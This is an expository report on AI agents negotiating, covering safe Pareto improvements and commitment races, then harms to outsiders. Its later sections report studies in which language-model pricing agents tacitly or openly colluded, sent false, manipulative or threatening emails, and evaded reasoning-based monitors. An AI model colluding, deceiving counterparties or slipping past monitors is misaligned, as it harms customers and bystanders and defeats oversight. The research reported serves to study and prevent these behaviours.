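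Under this rule both demands lapse, unlike with A's promise to back down, which B could exploit because B's own demand stayed in force. The talks could still end in deadlock, since the rule does not specify a division.

The main weakness is that either firm could commit itself outside the register, for example by signing a contract to pay a third party if it accepts less than 60 MW. The grid operator could refuse to connect a firm that did this, but only if it found out. It could also require applicants to use the register, and set that rule before either firm knows whose agent is faster. A firm that already expects to win the race has little reason to agree to it.

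### What to announce

If A does make a commitment, it should tell B immediately and provide whatever B needs to check it. An announcement without proof is easy to dismiss as a bluff, and B may then lock in a demand of its own.

A should also make it safe for B's agent to read A's program. The agent has a reason not to read it if the program demands more from agents that have. A can remove that reason by publishing a program that cannot detect whether B has read it, and by finalizing the program before B gets access. If A could still change the program, it could wait until B had accessed it and then raise its demand.

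It helps to announce in advance how the agent will treat others' commitments. A could state publicly that its agent gives no better terms to a firm that bound itself before the talks. The statement is useful only if B hears it before committing, so a line in the grid operator's published rules would help more than a message from A's agent halfway through the negotiation.

A doesn't have to tell B what it would accept as a last resort. If A has decided to take 40 MW rather than lose the connection, saying so would invite B to demand 60. The working limit described earlier lets the agent keep this private without lying.

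## Reducing the damage when talks fail

A waiting period can stop two demands from clashing by accident, but it doesn't make either firm ask for less. If A and B still disagree when the talks end, their losses depend on what happens next, which they can settle in advance. For example, they may agree that nobody should damage a transformer in the dispute, even if they never agree on who deserves the 50 MW.

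### Better outcomes without an agreed division

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements*, or SPIs, in 2022. An SPI is a change to how the parties bargain that makes someone better off in at least some cases and leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. It is called "safe" because this guarantee holds without anyone having to predict how the talks would have gone.

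Whether an agent accepts an ordinary agreement depends on what it expects to happen without one. Suppose someone proposes to settle a game of Chicken by tossing a coin to decide who dares and who yields, so that each side gets 3 on average. An agent that expects the other to yield anyway will refuse, because it expects to get 5 by daring. If both agents expect this, both refuse, although they can't both be right. Asking them what they expect doesn't help, because each has a reason to claim that it will dare.

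Most SPIs leave everyone's demands as they were and make failure less harmful. Surrogate goals do this by giving threats a harmless target. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes another kind, *simulated conflict*, in which the parties bargain exactly as before but, if the talks fail, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the territorial dispute described earlier, each country would lose 10 by fighting. Both would avoid that loss if they simulated the war and gave the territory to the simulated winner. However, the simulation would need accurate information about Country 2's strength, which Country 2 may not want to reveal.

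The parties can also remove only the worst part of a conflict. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then each tries to seize control without the device. This outcome is still terrible, but both prefer it to one in which the device is triggered.

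### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct SPIs from programs that can read each other. Each firm starts with a *default*, the program it would have used anyway, and wraps it in a procedure for replacing a wasteful result. A's program looks like this:

```
read B's program
if B's program does not renegotiate:
    play A's default against B's program
else:
    result = what A's default and B's default would produce
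    if both programs propose the same improvement on result:
        play A's part of that improvement
    else:
        play A's part of result
```

B's program has the same form. If both defaults demand 60 MW, there is no connection, and the programs can replace that outcome with a better one. A hasn't lowered its demand, and an opponent that doesn't renegotiate still faces A's original program.

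Each firm has a reason to add such a wrapper if it believes nobody will punish it for doing so. Specifically, firm A must be certain that any program that doesn't end up renegotiating with A's new program will treat it just as it would have treated the default. A then loses nothing when renegotiation fails and gains when it succeeds.

The firms may still disagree about the replacement, since A would like 80–20 and B would like 40–60. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of replacements instead of one. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap, rejecting any outcome if another in the overlap is better for both firms. If the sets don't overlap, the original result stands. The programs need a common rule for choosing within the overlap, but the firms have little reason to disagree about which rule to use, because each could adjust its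 set to get the same results under a different one.

The efficient divisions of the grid connection give A between 40 and 80 MW and B between 20 and 60. Suppose the defaults clash and leave both firms with nothing. A's program can then accept every outcome that gives B exactly 20 MW, B's lowest efficient share, and A between 40 and 80. B's program can accept every outcome that gives A exactly 40 MW, A's lowest efficient share, and B between 20 and 60. The only outcome in both sets is 40 MW for A and 20 MW for B. It leaves 40 MW idle, but both firms get a connection.

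A can make this offer without weakening its demand, because B would get 20 MW even if it conceded everything to A. Offering B 30 MW after a breakdown would undermine any demand by A for 80 MW, since B would do better to refuse and wait for the 30 MW.

A's set must also depend on B's program. Suppose the two programs would already have replaced the breakdown with 70 MW for A and 15 MW for B. If both programs also accepted 40 MW for A and 20 MW for B, the common rule might pick that outcome, and A would get 30 MW less. So A's program first calculates what A would have got without the addition, then adds only outcomes that are at least as good for A.

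The main theorem is that if a program could leave a player with less than its lowest efficient payoff, the player expects to do at least as well, given its beliefs, with a version that has these additions. If players add such outcomes whenever doing so doesn't make them worse off, each gets at least its lowest efficient payoff. This holds even if they disagree about what is fair or predict each other incorrectly.

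The theorem guarantees nothing beyond that. A may think B is quite likely to accept 80–20 as a replacement, and offering B 25 MW could lead B to reject it. If B thinks the same way about 40–60, they stop at 40–20, even though both could have had more.

The guarantee's value depends on the dispute. If each firm could use the whole 100 MW, one efficient division would give A nothing and another would give B nothing, so the guarantee would be zero. In Chicken, the lowest efficient payoff is 1, so the guarantee would give each side 1 instead of the −9 from a crash. The guarantee helps most when failure is worse than surrender, as in a war, and least when failure only means no deal.

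The argument also has a flaw, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out. The program offers its fallback to any program of the right type, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Suppose B would have accepted 50–50 after a breakdown. If A's program ensures that B gets 20 MW at worst, B might remove 50–50 from its set and hold out for 40–60. A would then be worse off for having made the offer, which contradicts the assumption that nobody punishes the offer. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only if B's program doesn't become more demanding in response. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

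### Shrinking the stakes and keeping the game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's original theory avoids assumptions about what the players expect from each other. It makes two assumptions about how they play instead.

One is that players never choose a *strictly dominated* action, meaning one that always gives them a lower payoff than some other action. Analysts can delete such actions from a game, then delete any that become dominated as a result, without changing how the players play it.

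The argument depends more on the other assumption, that players treat strategically identical games identically. Two games are strategically identical if their actions match one to one and each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant. Under this assumption, a player who would dare in the first game should make the matching move in the second. This is plausible for ideally rational players, because rescaling their payoffs this way doesn't change which gambles they prefer. It is less certain for language models, which have divided the same surplus differently when researchers reworded the prompt. A principal could test its agent by having it play both versions many times.

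In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld use these assumptions to build *token games*. The agents play a game whose moves mean nothing in themselves, such as writing "dare" or "yield" on slips of paper and revealing them at the same time. Their principals have already committed to a real action, and if necessary a payment, for each combination of slips.

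Their main example adds one action to the earlier Chicken game by letting B concede. In the grid example, B could shut its site down, so that A earns 8 and B gets 0. B would never choose this by itself, because yielding always brings it at least 1. But the firms together earn 8 when B concedes and at most 6 otherwise, so they can gain by arranging it.

The token game turns every payoff v into v/2 + 2.5. The table gives A's payoff first, in millions of dollars.

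| Slips | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes, A pays B 4 |
| A dares, B yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes, A pays B 3 |
| A yields, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes, A pays B 5 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery between a real crash and both yielding |

In the second row, for example, A earns 8 from having the connection to itself and pays B 3, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. In the last row, the lottery must produce a crash with probability 5/12, because 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2.

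Most payoffs rise and none fall. The incentives don't change, so in the mixed equilibrium each agent still dares one time in six, but its expected payoff rises from 2.67 to about 3.83.

The firms keep some risk of a crash even though they control what happens, because a painless crash would remove the reason to yield. If they treat both sides alike, −2 each is also the best they can do in a crash. Shrinking the gaps between payoffs any further would either leave a lone darer with less than 5 or require the firms to earn more than 8 together. They could reach −2 each without damaging real equipment if B conceded, A paid B 4, and each firm then destroyed 6.

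Destroying money can help even when the firms can't pay each other. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, an outcome worth 4 to one player and 0 to the other has to become worth 5 and 0. The players can't raise the first player's payoff above 4 without also raising the second's above 0, so the second player must destroy whatever it gains, which puts it back at 0. In two-player games, whenever an SPI exists only because players can destroy money, it can benefit only one of them. The other loses nothing by agreeing but has no positive reason to agree.

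Payments can create an SPI even if no player has an unused action like conceding. Suppose A gets 6 instead of 5 when it alone dares, which gives that outcome the highest total, 7. When the slips have A yielding and B daring, the firms can instead have A dare, B yield, and A pay B 4. A then gets 2 instead of 1, and B still gets 5. The same approach raises A's payoff in a crash from −9 to −6. B again gains nothing in any outcome.

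In the original Chicken game, where nobody can concede, payments alone can't help. Every outcome except the crash already has the maximum total of 6, and softening only the crash would change the incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an *outside bettor*. The firms bind themselves to yield in practice, whatever is written on the slips, and then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff for the moves on the slips. If both slips read "dare", each firm must end up with −9, which leaves 24 over. Before the agents play, the firms sell the right to receive this 24. A buyer who puts the chance of a clash at 1/36 would pay up to 2/3, and the firms split the price. Each firm then expects 3, the same as if crashes never happened.

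The race to lock in 60 MW works the same way. In 4 per cent of cases, both firms locked in and lost the whole 100 MW. If they could put a money value on the megawatts, the right to be paid the value of 100 MW after a clash would sell for up to the value of 4 MW. At that maximum price, each firm's expected share would rise from 48 to 50 MW.

The scheme has strict conditions. The firms must make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They must not learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely an outsider thinks a clash is. The buyer profits from a clash, so it must have no way to influence the agents. The firms must also set aside 24 million dollars, four times what they earn together when all goes well, or the buyer might never be paid. If no outsider will bet, two unrelated pairs of firms could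 promise each other their leftover money instead.

### How often an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested these methods on two-player games with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. They generated 50,000 games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions and compared token games with two alternatives. In the first, the players agree on a single outcome that beats everything they might otherwise have reached. In the second, Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, principals tell their agents to play part of the game as though the payoffs were different.

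| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| Single agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0% |
| Substitute payoffs | 6.4% | 0% |
| Substitute payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments matter far more for token games than for the other methods. But in most of the games where a token game with payments works, one player gains nothing from it. If that player can hold up the arrangement, it will probably want a share of the gains, and giving it one would change the payoffs the method has to preserve.

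Real disputes differ from the random tables of numbers used in the tests. For example, when two firms divide a fixed quantity that is worth the same to both, all the efficient outcomes have the same total, and payments can't produce a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), as in the original Chicken game. The tests are therefore better evidence about which method works in the widest range of cases than about how many actual negotiations it would improve.

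### Why a party might refuse

An SPI makes everyone better off if they keep their original strategies. But agents that know failure will be cheap may choose different ones.

In Chicken, renegotiation can leave both agents worse off. A crash would bring each side 1 instead of −9, so an agent that counts on renegotiation has no reason to yield. Daring brings 5 instead of 3 if the other agent yields, and both choices bring 1 if the other dares. Two such agents would always dare and get 1 each, although they could have expected 2.67 each in the mixed equilibrium without renegotiation. Token games avoid this problem because they shrink all the payoffs in proportion.

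The same safety net would help agents that misjudge each other. If each wrongly believes that the other will yield, both dare with or without the safety net, and having it raises each agent's payoff by 10. Reducing the damage from failed talks therefore helps most when agents are overconfident. It is most dangerous when they calculate well and adjust their demands to the reduced damage.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to keep demands from rising. One is *participation independence*, which an agent satisfies if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side not taken part in the SPI. If A meets this condition, joining doesn't worsen B's bargaining position. The condition holds automatically when firms submit their programs simultaneously, as in the renegotiation theorem, because A can't adjust its demand to B's choice.

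*Foreknowledge independence* is stricter than participation independence. It requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B would not take part. Suppose A demands 60 per cent whether or not B joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that B would stay out. A then satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

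DiGiovanni says that the exact argument for the stricter condition is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The Chicken example is a reason to take the condition seriously. An agent that always dares because it expects a crash to do little harm makes the same choice whether or not the other side has joined, so it meets the weaker condition. The other side should still join, since a payoff of 1 is better than −9, but the agent's expectation has already led it to dare. The stricter condition also protects against a partner that does not join, because the agent will not have raised its demand in the false expectation that failure would do little harm.

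Foreknowledge independence is hard to achieve over a long period. A principal that expects to use an SPI in twenty years may train its agents and make other decisions differently in the meantime. In a single negotiation, A could let a person or model that doesn't know about the fallback set its demand, and attach the fallback afterwards.

Joining an SPI might also make a party look weak. A summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page lists "signalling aggressiveness" among the reasons an agent might opt out. If hard bargainers tend to refuse SPIs, B may take A's willingness to use one as a sign that A will give way. DiGiovanni accepts that agents might base their demands on a crude fact, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, partly because they fear that knowing more would make them exploitable. This would undermine the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation.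 A grid operator could reduce the problem by putting the same fallback in every connection contract, so that accepting it reveals nothing about a firm.

The parties may also want different SPIs, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the *SPI selection problem*. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, players disagreed more often under methods that offered more possibilities. Among the games where both players could gain, their favourite SPIs conflicted in 63 per cent of cases for token games with payments, compared with 3 per cent for substitute payoffs without payments. These figures assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. In practice, an SPI's worth to a player depends on how that player expects the talks to go, which it may have reason to hide.

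The 40–20 guarantee is a partial answer, because the firms reach it without having to agree on an SPI. To get anything better, they have to bargain again, but if those talks fail, they get the guarantee instead of nothing.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection to some of these arguments. Even if A prefers its default with an SPI to its default alone, it may prefer a third option to both, such as a tougher demand with no SPI. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to close this gap by starting from any program a player might consider and showing that the player would be willing to add renegotiation to it.

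That approach requires each firm to verify what the other's program would have done in circumstances that never arose. A has to know that its joining didn't lead B to demand more, and A can't tell this from B's final offer. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might be easier to check, because B would only have to confirm that A's agent has the new goal and full authority to bargain.

### Choices that close the option

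DiGiovanni thinks capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, unless earlier choices prevent it. Early systems or their developers might bind a successor to a policy that rules out SPIs. They might also leave the successor able to use an SPI but destroy the other side's reasons to agree to it.

Timing could matter for both surrogate goals and renegotiation. A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that already has the goal stands to lose when someone carries out a threat against it, so it has no reason to make reckless demands. If the demands come first, whoever sets them can ignore that risk. The renegotiation theorem assumes that both sides commit without seeing each other's choice. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the core argument holds without this assumption, but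 he has not yet checked this precisely.

The Center plans to test whether language models make these mistakes. It would look for models that recommend irrevocable commitments without considering alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, or reject one because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations in which agents delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models reason poorly about SPIs, though he finds them helpful for some conceptual tasks. One of the first remedies he wants to try is giving models good explanations of SPIs to read.

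The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) adds that the group is building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs, but that very limited staff capacity is holding back progress. The group ran a four-week online course in August to bring in more people. It has since published plans for 2027, which it expects to revise as experts comment. Its list of research includes a guide to running the evaluations, but no results from them. For now, the claim that models would mishandle SPIs rests on researchers' impressions and theoretical arguments.

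### A fallback for the grid connection

A and B can use the basic idea without programs that read each other. Their contract with the operator could state what each firm receives if their demands are incompatible at the deadline, but the figures would be difficult to choose.

The theoretical guarantee of 40 MW for A and 20 MW for B would be a poor choice if the firms could still adjust their demands to it. In the race described earlier, each agent can lock in 60 MW. If B has locked in, A gets 40 MW whether it gives way or locks in too, so A risks nothing by locking in. If A has locked in, B gets 40 MW by giving way but only 20 MW by locking in too. A would therefore lock in and B would probably concede, so a rule meant only to soften failure would give A an advantage.

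A lower fallback does less harm. If it gave A 20 MW and B 10 MW, A would lock in if it thought the chance that B had locked in was below one-third, and B would lock in if it thought the chance that A had was below one-quarter. Without any fallback, the threshold is one-fifth for both. The firms would therefore clash somewhat more often than with no fallback, but each would have a small connection to run part of its site while they tried again.

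The operator could also ask both firms to submit sealed demands before it offers a fallback. This comes close to foreknowledge independence the first time, but firms that deal with the operator regularly will learn to expect the offer. If failure would only leave a connection idle, the operator can keep the fallback low and let the firms bear most of the loss. If failure would damage equipment, the operator should install a breaker that cuts both sites off first, even if this makes the firms bolder. It should also charge them enough for each cut-off that yielding remains worthwhile.

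## Protecting people outside the deal

A breaker that cuts off both data centres saves the firms' equipment but may leave the houses on the same line without power. The bargaining rules and safe Pareto improvements described so far do not count that loss, because they compare outcomes only for the parties to the talks.

### How outsiders lose

The simplest way to harm outsiders is to pass a cost on to them, as in the earlier example where A and B agree to draw full power on winter evenings. Suppose this earns the two firms an extra $50,000 in total, and the resulting outages cost nearby households $80,000. The firms' agents still have good reason to agree.

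Bystanders also suffer when someone carries out a threat. If B blocks the access road, A's building contractor loses work over a dispute it had no part in. The surrogate goal described earlier would protect the contractor as well as A, because nobody else suffers when B burns its own money.

Outsiders sometimes benefit when talks fail. Two sellers that can't agree on a price go on competing, and their customers pay less. Conditional commitments would help these sellers stick to a secret agreement, and a fallback that softens a price war would be a safe Pareto improvement for the sellers at their customers' expense.

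### What a cartel takes from its customers

Suppose firms A and B both sell computing time, which costs them nothing to supply. If they sell Q units in total, the price is 100 − Q dollars per unit. When A sells a units and B sells b, A earns a(100 − a − b), which is largest at a = (100 − b)/2. The same holds for B, so in equilibrium each firm sells 33.3 units. In a cartel, the two firms maximise their joint profit by selling 50 units in total, or 25 each.

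Customers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, which totals Q²/2 with this demand.

| | Competition in quantities | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 66.7 | 50 |
| Price | $33.33 | $50 |
| Joint profit | $2,222 | $2,500 |
| Customers' gain | $2,222 | $1,250 |
| Total gain | $4,444 | $3,750 |

The firms gain $278 and their customers lose $972. Nobody gets the other $694, because some customers who would have bought at $33.33 now buy nothing.

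Each firm is tempted to cheat on the cartel. If B sells 25 units, A does best by selling 37.5, which brings it $1,406 instead of $1,250. B can deter this by going back to competition for good if A cheats. A would then gain $156 once and lose $139 in every later period. If d is the discount factor for one period, cheating doesn't pay when 139d/(1 − d) is at least 156, which means d is about 0.53 or more. For sellers that reset their prices every day, d is close to 1 because money a day later is worth almost as much, so the punishment is strong enough.

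With five sellers, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.64, because each seller has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to protect and more to gain by cheating. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high in this way without an explicit agreement.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that fairly simple programs can learn this kind of strategy. Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. After enough practice in a simulated market, they charged more than the competitive price. When a competitor cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually raised it again over several periods. Sceptics pointed out that the programs needed long and costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them.

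Language models don't need such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could see past prices but not talk to each other. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. In 42 runs, prices consistently settled above the competitive level.

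A small change in the agents' instructions affected how much customers paid. In half the runs, Fish and colleagues instructed the agents not to undermine profitability. In the other half, they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, and profits came close to the most that a single owner of both firms could earn. The researchers also rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This led the agents to set higher prices, so fear of retaliation appears to be part of the cause.

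High prices are less common when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. They instructed a "patient" agent to value future profits and a "short-sighted" one to value only present profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
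| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using models of different sizes did not protect customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The jump to 36 per cent with three sellers suggests that adding one competitor may not be enough to protect them either.

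The information agents see and how they set prices can also affect how much customers pay. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every period could still keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw a summary of their own profits and only occasionally chose a set of prices to draw from at random. When the two kinds of agent competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

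### Is anyone enforcing the high prices?

A high price alone does not show that sellers would punish a price cut. To test for punishment, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets.

In the pricing game, Q-learning programs punished price cuts by lowering their own prices by 1.3 times the original cut. Of nine language-model agents that relied on prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, whereas a seller maximising only its current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their own findings hold for GPT-5.2.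 Tran and Yu ran shorter sessions, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, so it remains unclear how often GPT-5.2 colludes.

Agents built on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned different pricing strategies depending on the rival they trained against. Those trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to charge high prices but never to punish price cuts. Some of those trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. Both kinds earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit when paired with copies of themselves. A seller that cut its price by 10 per cent came out ahead among agents trained against the copying rival, but among those trained against the undercutting rival it lost money in four of nine training runs.

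Customers pay the same in both markets, so Keppo and colleagues have a point when they argue that prices matter more than the reasoning behind them. But the two markets need different remedies, because a new seller with a more competitive agent could profitably undercut the first pair, while the second pair would retaliate.

### Agents that can talk to each other

When sellers can exchange messages, they can fix prices openly. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents selling identical goods used messages to coordinate, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. In one case, an agent tried a higher price and the others followed, step by step. In another, the agents agreed at the outset to fix prices.

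*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 simulations in which typically four AI agents each ran a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. Each agent kept its own profits and could email the others. Across the simulations, the agents came from 13 leading models. Another model classified the 2,583 emails, and software checked their factual claims against the simulations' records.

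About 12.6 per cent of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion. Collusion accounted for about a fifth of these, or roughly 70 emails. In one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to join others in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The agents' instructions were to run a profitable business, and neither encouraged nor prohibited collusion.

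These figures count proposals, whether or not prices rose afterwards, so they don't show how much customers lost. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 stood out for the share of their misaligned emails that proposed explicit collusion. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that one badly behaved agent could draw others in.

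### Do instructions or monitoring stop it?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested remedies for collusion, including the obvious one of telling the agents not to collude, on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Two copies of the model competed over 300 periods in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and a cartel would charge about $1.93. In the table, a profit gain of 0 per cent means competitive profits and 100 per cent means cartel profits.

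| Treatment | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Also told that behaviour and thoughts are monitored | $1.57 | 28% |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| Also given a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 1% |
| Fined by a "warden" model | $1.64 | 39% |
| Internal activity altered to favour competition | $1.49 | 1% |

The instruction to avoid collusion reduced profits but raised prices, so both the firms and their customers were worse off. The model seems to have become worse at pricing rather than more competitive. The instruction would have looked like a success to anyone who measured only profits. The averages come from 20 runs and vary widely, but there is no sign in them that the instruction helped customers.

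Stronger models follow such instructions better. The same prompts worked better on GPT-5.4, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini also responded to instructions to avoid collusion. A firm should include the instruction, then measure the prices its agent charges.

Reading an agent's reasoning is a weak check for collusion. When the researchers altered the small model's internal activity, its profit gain ranged from 1 to 78 per cent, but a model that read its reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. A panel of seven models could not detect the change either. Ordinary training might not separate reasoning from behaviour as sharply as this intervention did. But Tran and Yu also found a mismatch in unaltered models, where most pricing agents that wrote about price wars never started one. A monitor that relied on their notes would have raised false alarms.

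### Sharing a resource without exhausting it

Agents that share a fishery or a river need to limit their use of it. Members of a cartel also restrain themselves, but here restraint can benefit everyone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation with three scenarios in which agents fish in a lake, graze sheep on a pasture, or run factories that pollute. After each round of harvesting, the agents can discuss what to do next.

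*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules. The lake holds at most 100 units, and each agent privately decides how much to take. Whatever remains doubles, up to 100, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. The simulation lasts up to 12 rounds.

Five agents can therefore take 10 units each in every round. The lake falls to 50 and recovers to 100 each time, and the group harvests 600 units over 12 rounds. If each agent tries to take 12 instead, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third round they empty the lake, for a total harvest of only 160 units. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) defines the sustainability threshold as the most that agents can take without causing this decline. It starts at 50 units and shrinks if the agents exceed it.

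The agents choose their harvests privately, but discussion can help because each agent's harvest is made public during it, so the group can agree on a limit and press anyone who exceeded it. *Theory of Scene* removes the discussion, along with a hint about what would happen if everyone took the same amount, so that its agents can coordinate only through the record of past harvests.

In the shared-resource experiment by Yao and colleagues described earlier, newer models still sometimes claimed more in total than the whole stock, even after exchanging messages. Unlike in GovSim, an excessive total immediately wiped out the round's rewards. Delayed damage may be harder to avoid, since an agent has to work out how this month's catch will affect later ones.

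Even perfect cooperation in GovSim would not show that agents protect outsiders. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which ran the simulation with GPT-4.1 and other models, measured survival time, survival rate, total harvest, inequality and overuse. All five measures concern the stock or the agents that use it. In the twelfth round, the five agents would gain most by emptying the lake, which would leave no fish for whoever came next. In the pollution scenario, no agent represents the people who live downstream.

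The fishing agents' restraint may also raise the price of fish. An agreement to limit the catch can protect the lake, exploit customers, or both, and its wording may be the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, someone has to compare the agreed limit with what the lake can sustain. If the lake could support a catch of 50 units a year and the agents agreed on 30, conservation would not explain the difference.

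### When other people gain

Better bargaining can also benefit people who don't use AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three. They traded coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different people, over nine turns. In one of the games, players could let an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash make their offers and decisions.

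In an earlier study without AI, players gained on average 17.9 per cent of the most that a group could gain together. With the agent available, the average was 2.8 percentage points higher. About 51 per cent of the improvement went to players who used the agent to make offers, and the rest went to players who did not. Non-users gained an average of 21.8 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for users.

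The agent seems to have helped others by proposing larger and less even trades than people usually do. Recipients gained more from these offers, while proposers gained slightly less per accepted trade. When people could instead edit the AI's suggestions, they often filtered out such offers, and most of the benefit disappeared.

The evidence for this spillover is weak. The non-users' gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues treat the split between users and non-users as exploratory. Non-users chose not to delegate, so they may have differed from users in skill or confidence.

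Most importantly, the non-users took part in the bargaining, so they could reject any offer that would leave them worse off. A household can't reject a deal between others that cuts off its power. The result is a reason not to discourage delegation in general, but it doesn't show that outsiders are safe.

### Giving outsiders a representative or a veto

One way to protect outsiders is to bring them into the talks. A representative of the households could attend the negotiation between A and B, perhaps with the power to block the deal. Since the winter-evening plan earns the firms $50,000 and costs the households $80,000, the firms could not pay enough to win the households' consent. If the outages cost the households only $20,000, any payment between $20,000 and $50,000 would leave both sides better off. A customers' veto would also stop the cartel, because the sellers gain $278 and would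 have to compensate the customers for a loss of $972.

But a veto turns outsiders into another bargaining party, who can demand more than they would lose. Suppose four neighbourhoods would each lose $5,000, each has a veto, and each demands $15,000. The demands add up to $60,000, which is more than the firms would earn, so a deal that could have benefited everyone fails. The neighbourhoods also have a reason to exaggerate their losses. One representative for all four would reduce these problems but might neglect the smallest neighbourhood or accept a favour from the firms.

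Deciding who counts as affected is also hard. If A's data centre offers a cheaper service, a rival firm will lose customers. Giving that rival a veto would protect it from competition and harm the customers. The right to object should therefore cover harms such as outages and pollution, but not business lost to a better offer. People who will move to the area in ten years can't appoint a representative, so a public body would have to speak for them.

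For smaller harms, a right to be heard may be enough. The grid operator could publish the proposed terms two weeks before they take effect and accept objections during that time. This delays every deal and helps only people who notice and understand the announcement. An AI agent could watch for such notices on behalf of many households at little cost.

### Charging the parties for the harm

If the operator charged A and B the full $80,000 for the outages, they would drop the winter-evening plan. If the outages cost $20,000, the firms would pay and go ahead. Unlike a veto, a charge doesn't require anyone's consent, so nobody can hold out for more. The operator needs to know only the total harm to set the charge, but it has to identify the households if it wants to compensate them.

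Charges can also make dangerous standoffs rarer. In the game of Chicken described earlier, both firms dare, and so crash, in 1 of 36 cases. Suppose a crash also does $30 million of damage to the neighbourhood, and each firm must pay half. A crash then costs each firm $24 million instead of $9 million. In the new mixed equilibrium, each firm dares with probability 2/27, so they crash in about 1 of 182 cases. Agents that misjudge each other may still crash, but the neighbours would receive compensation if the firms could afford it.

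Someone has to measure the harm, and the firms will dispute the figures. If the charge is too low, firms can pay it and keep doing damage. Some harms appear only after many years, when the firm responsible may no longer exist, so the operator might require a deposit or insurance.

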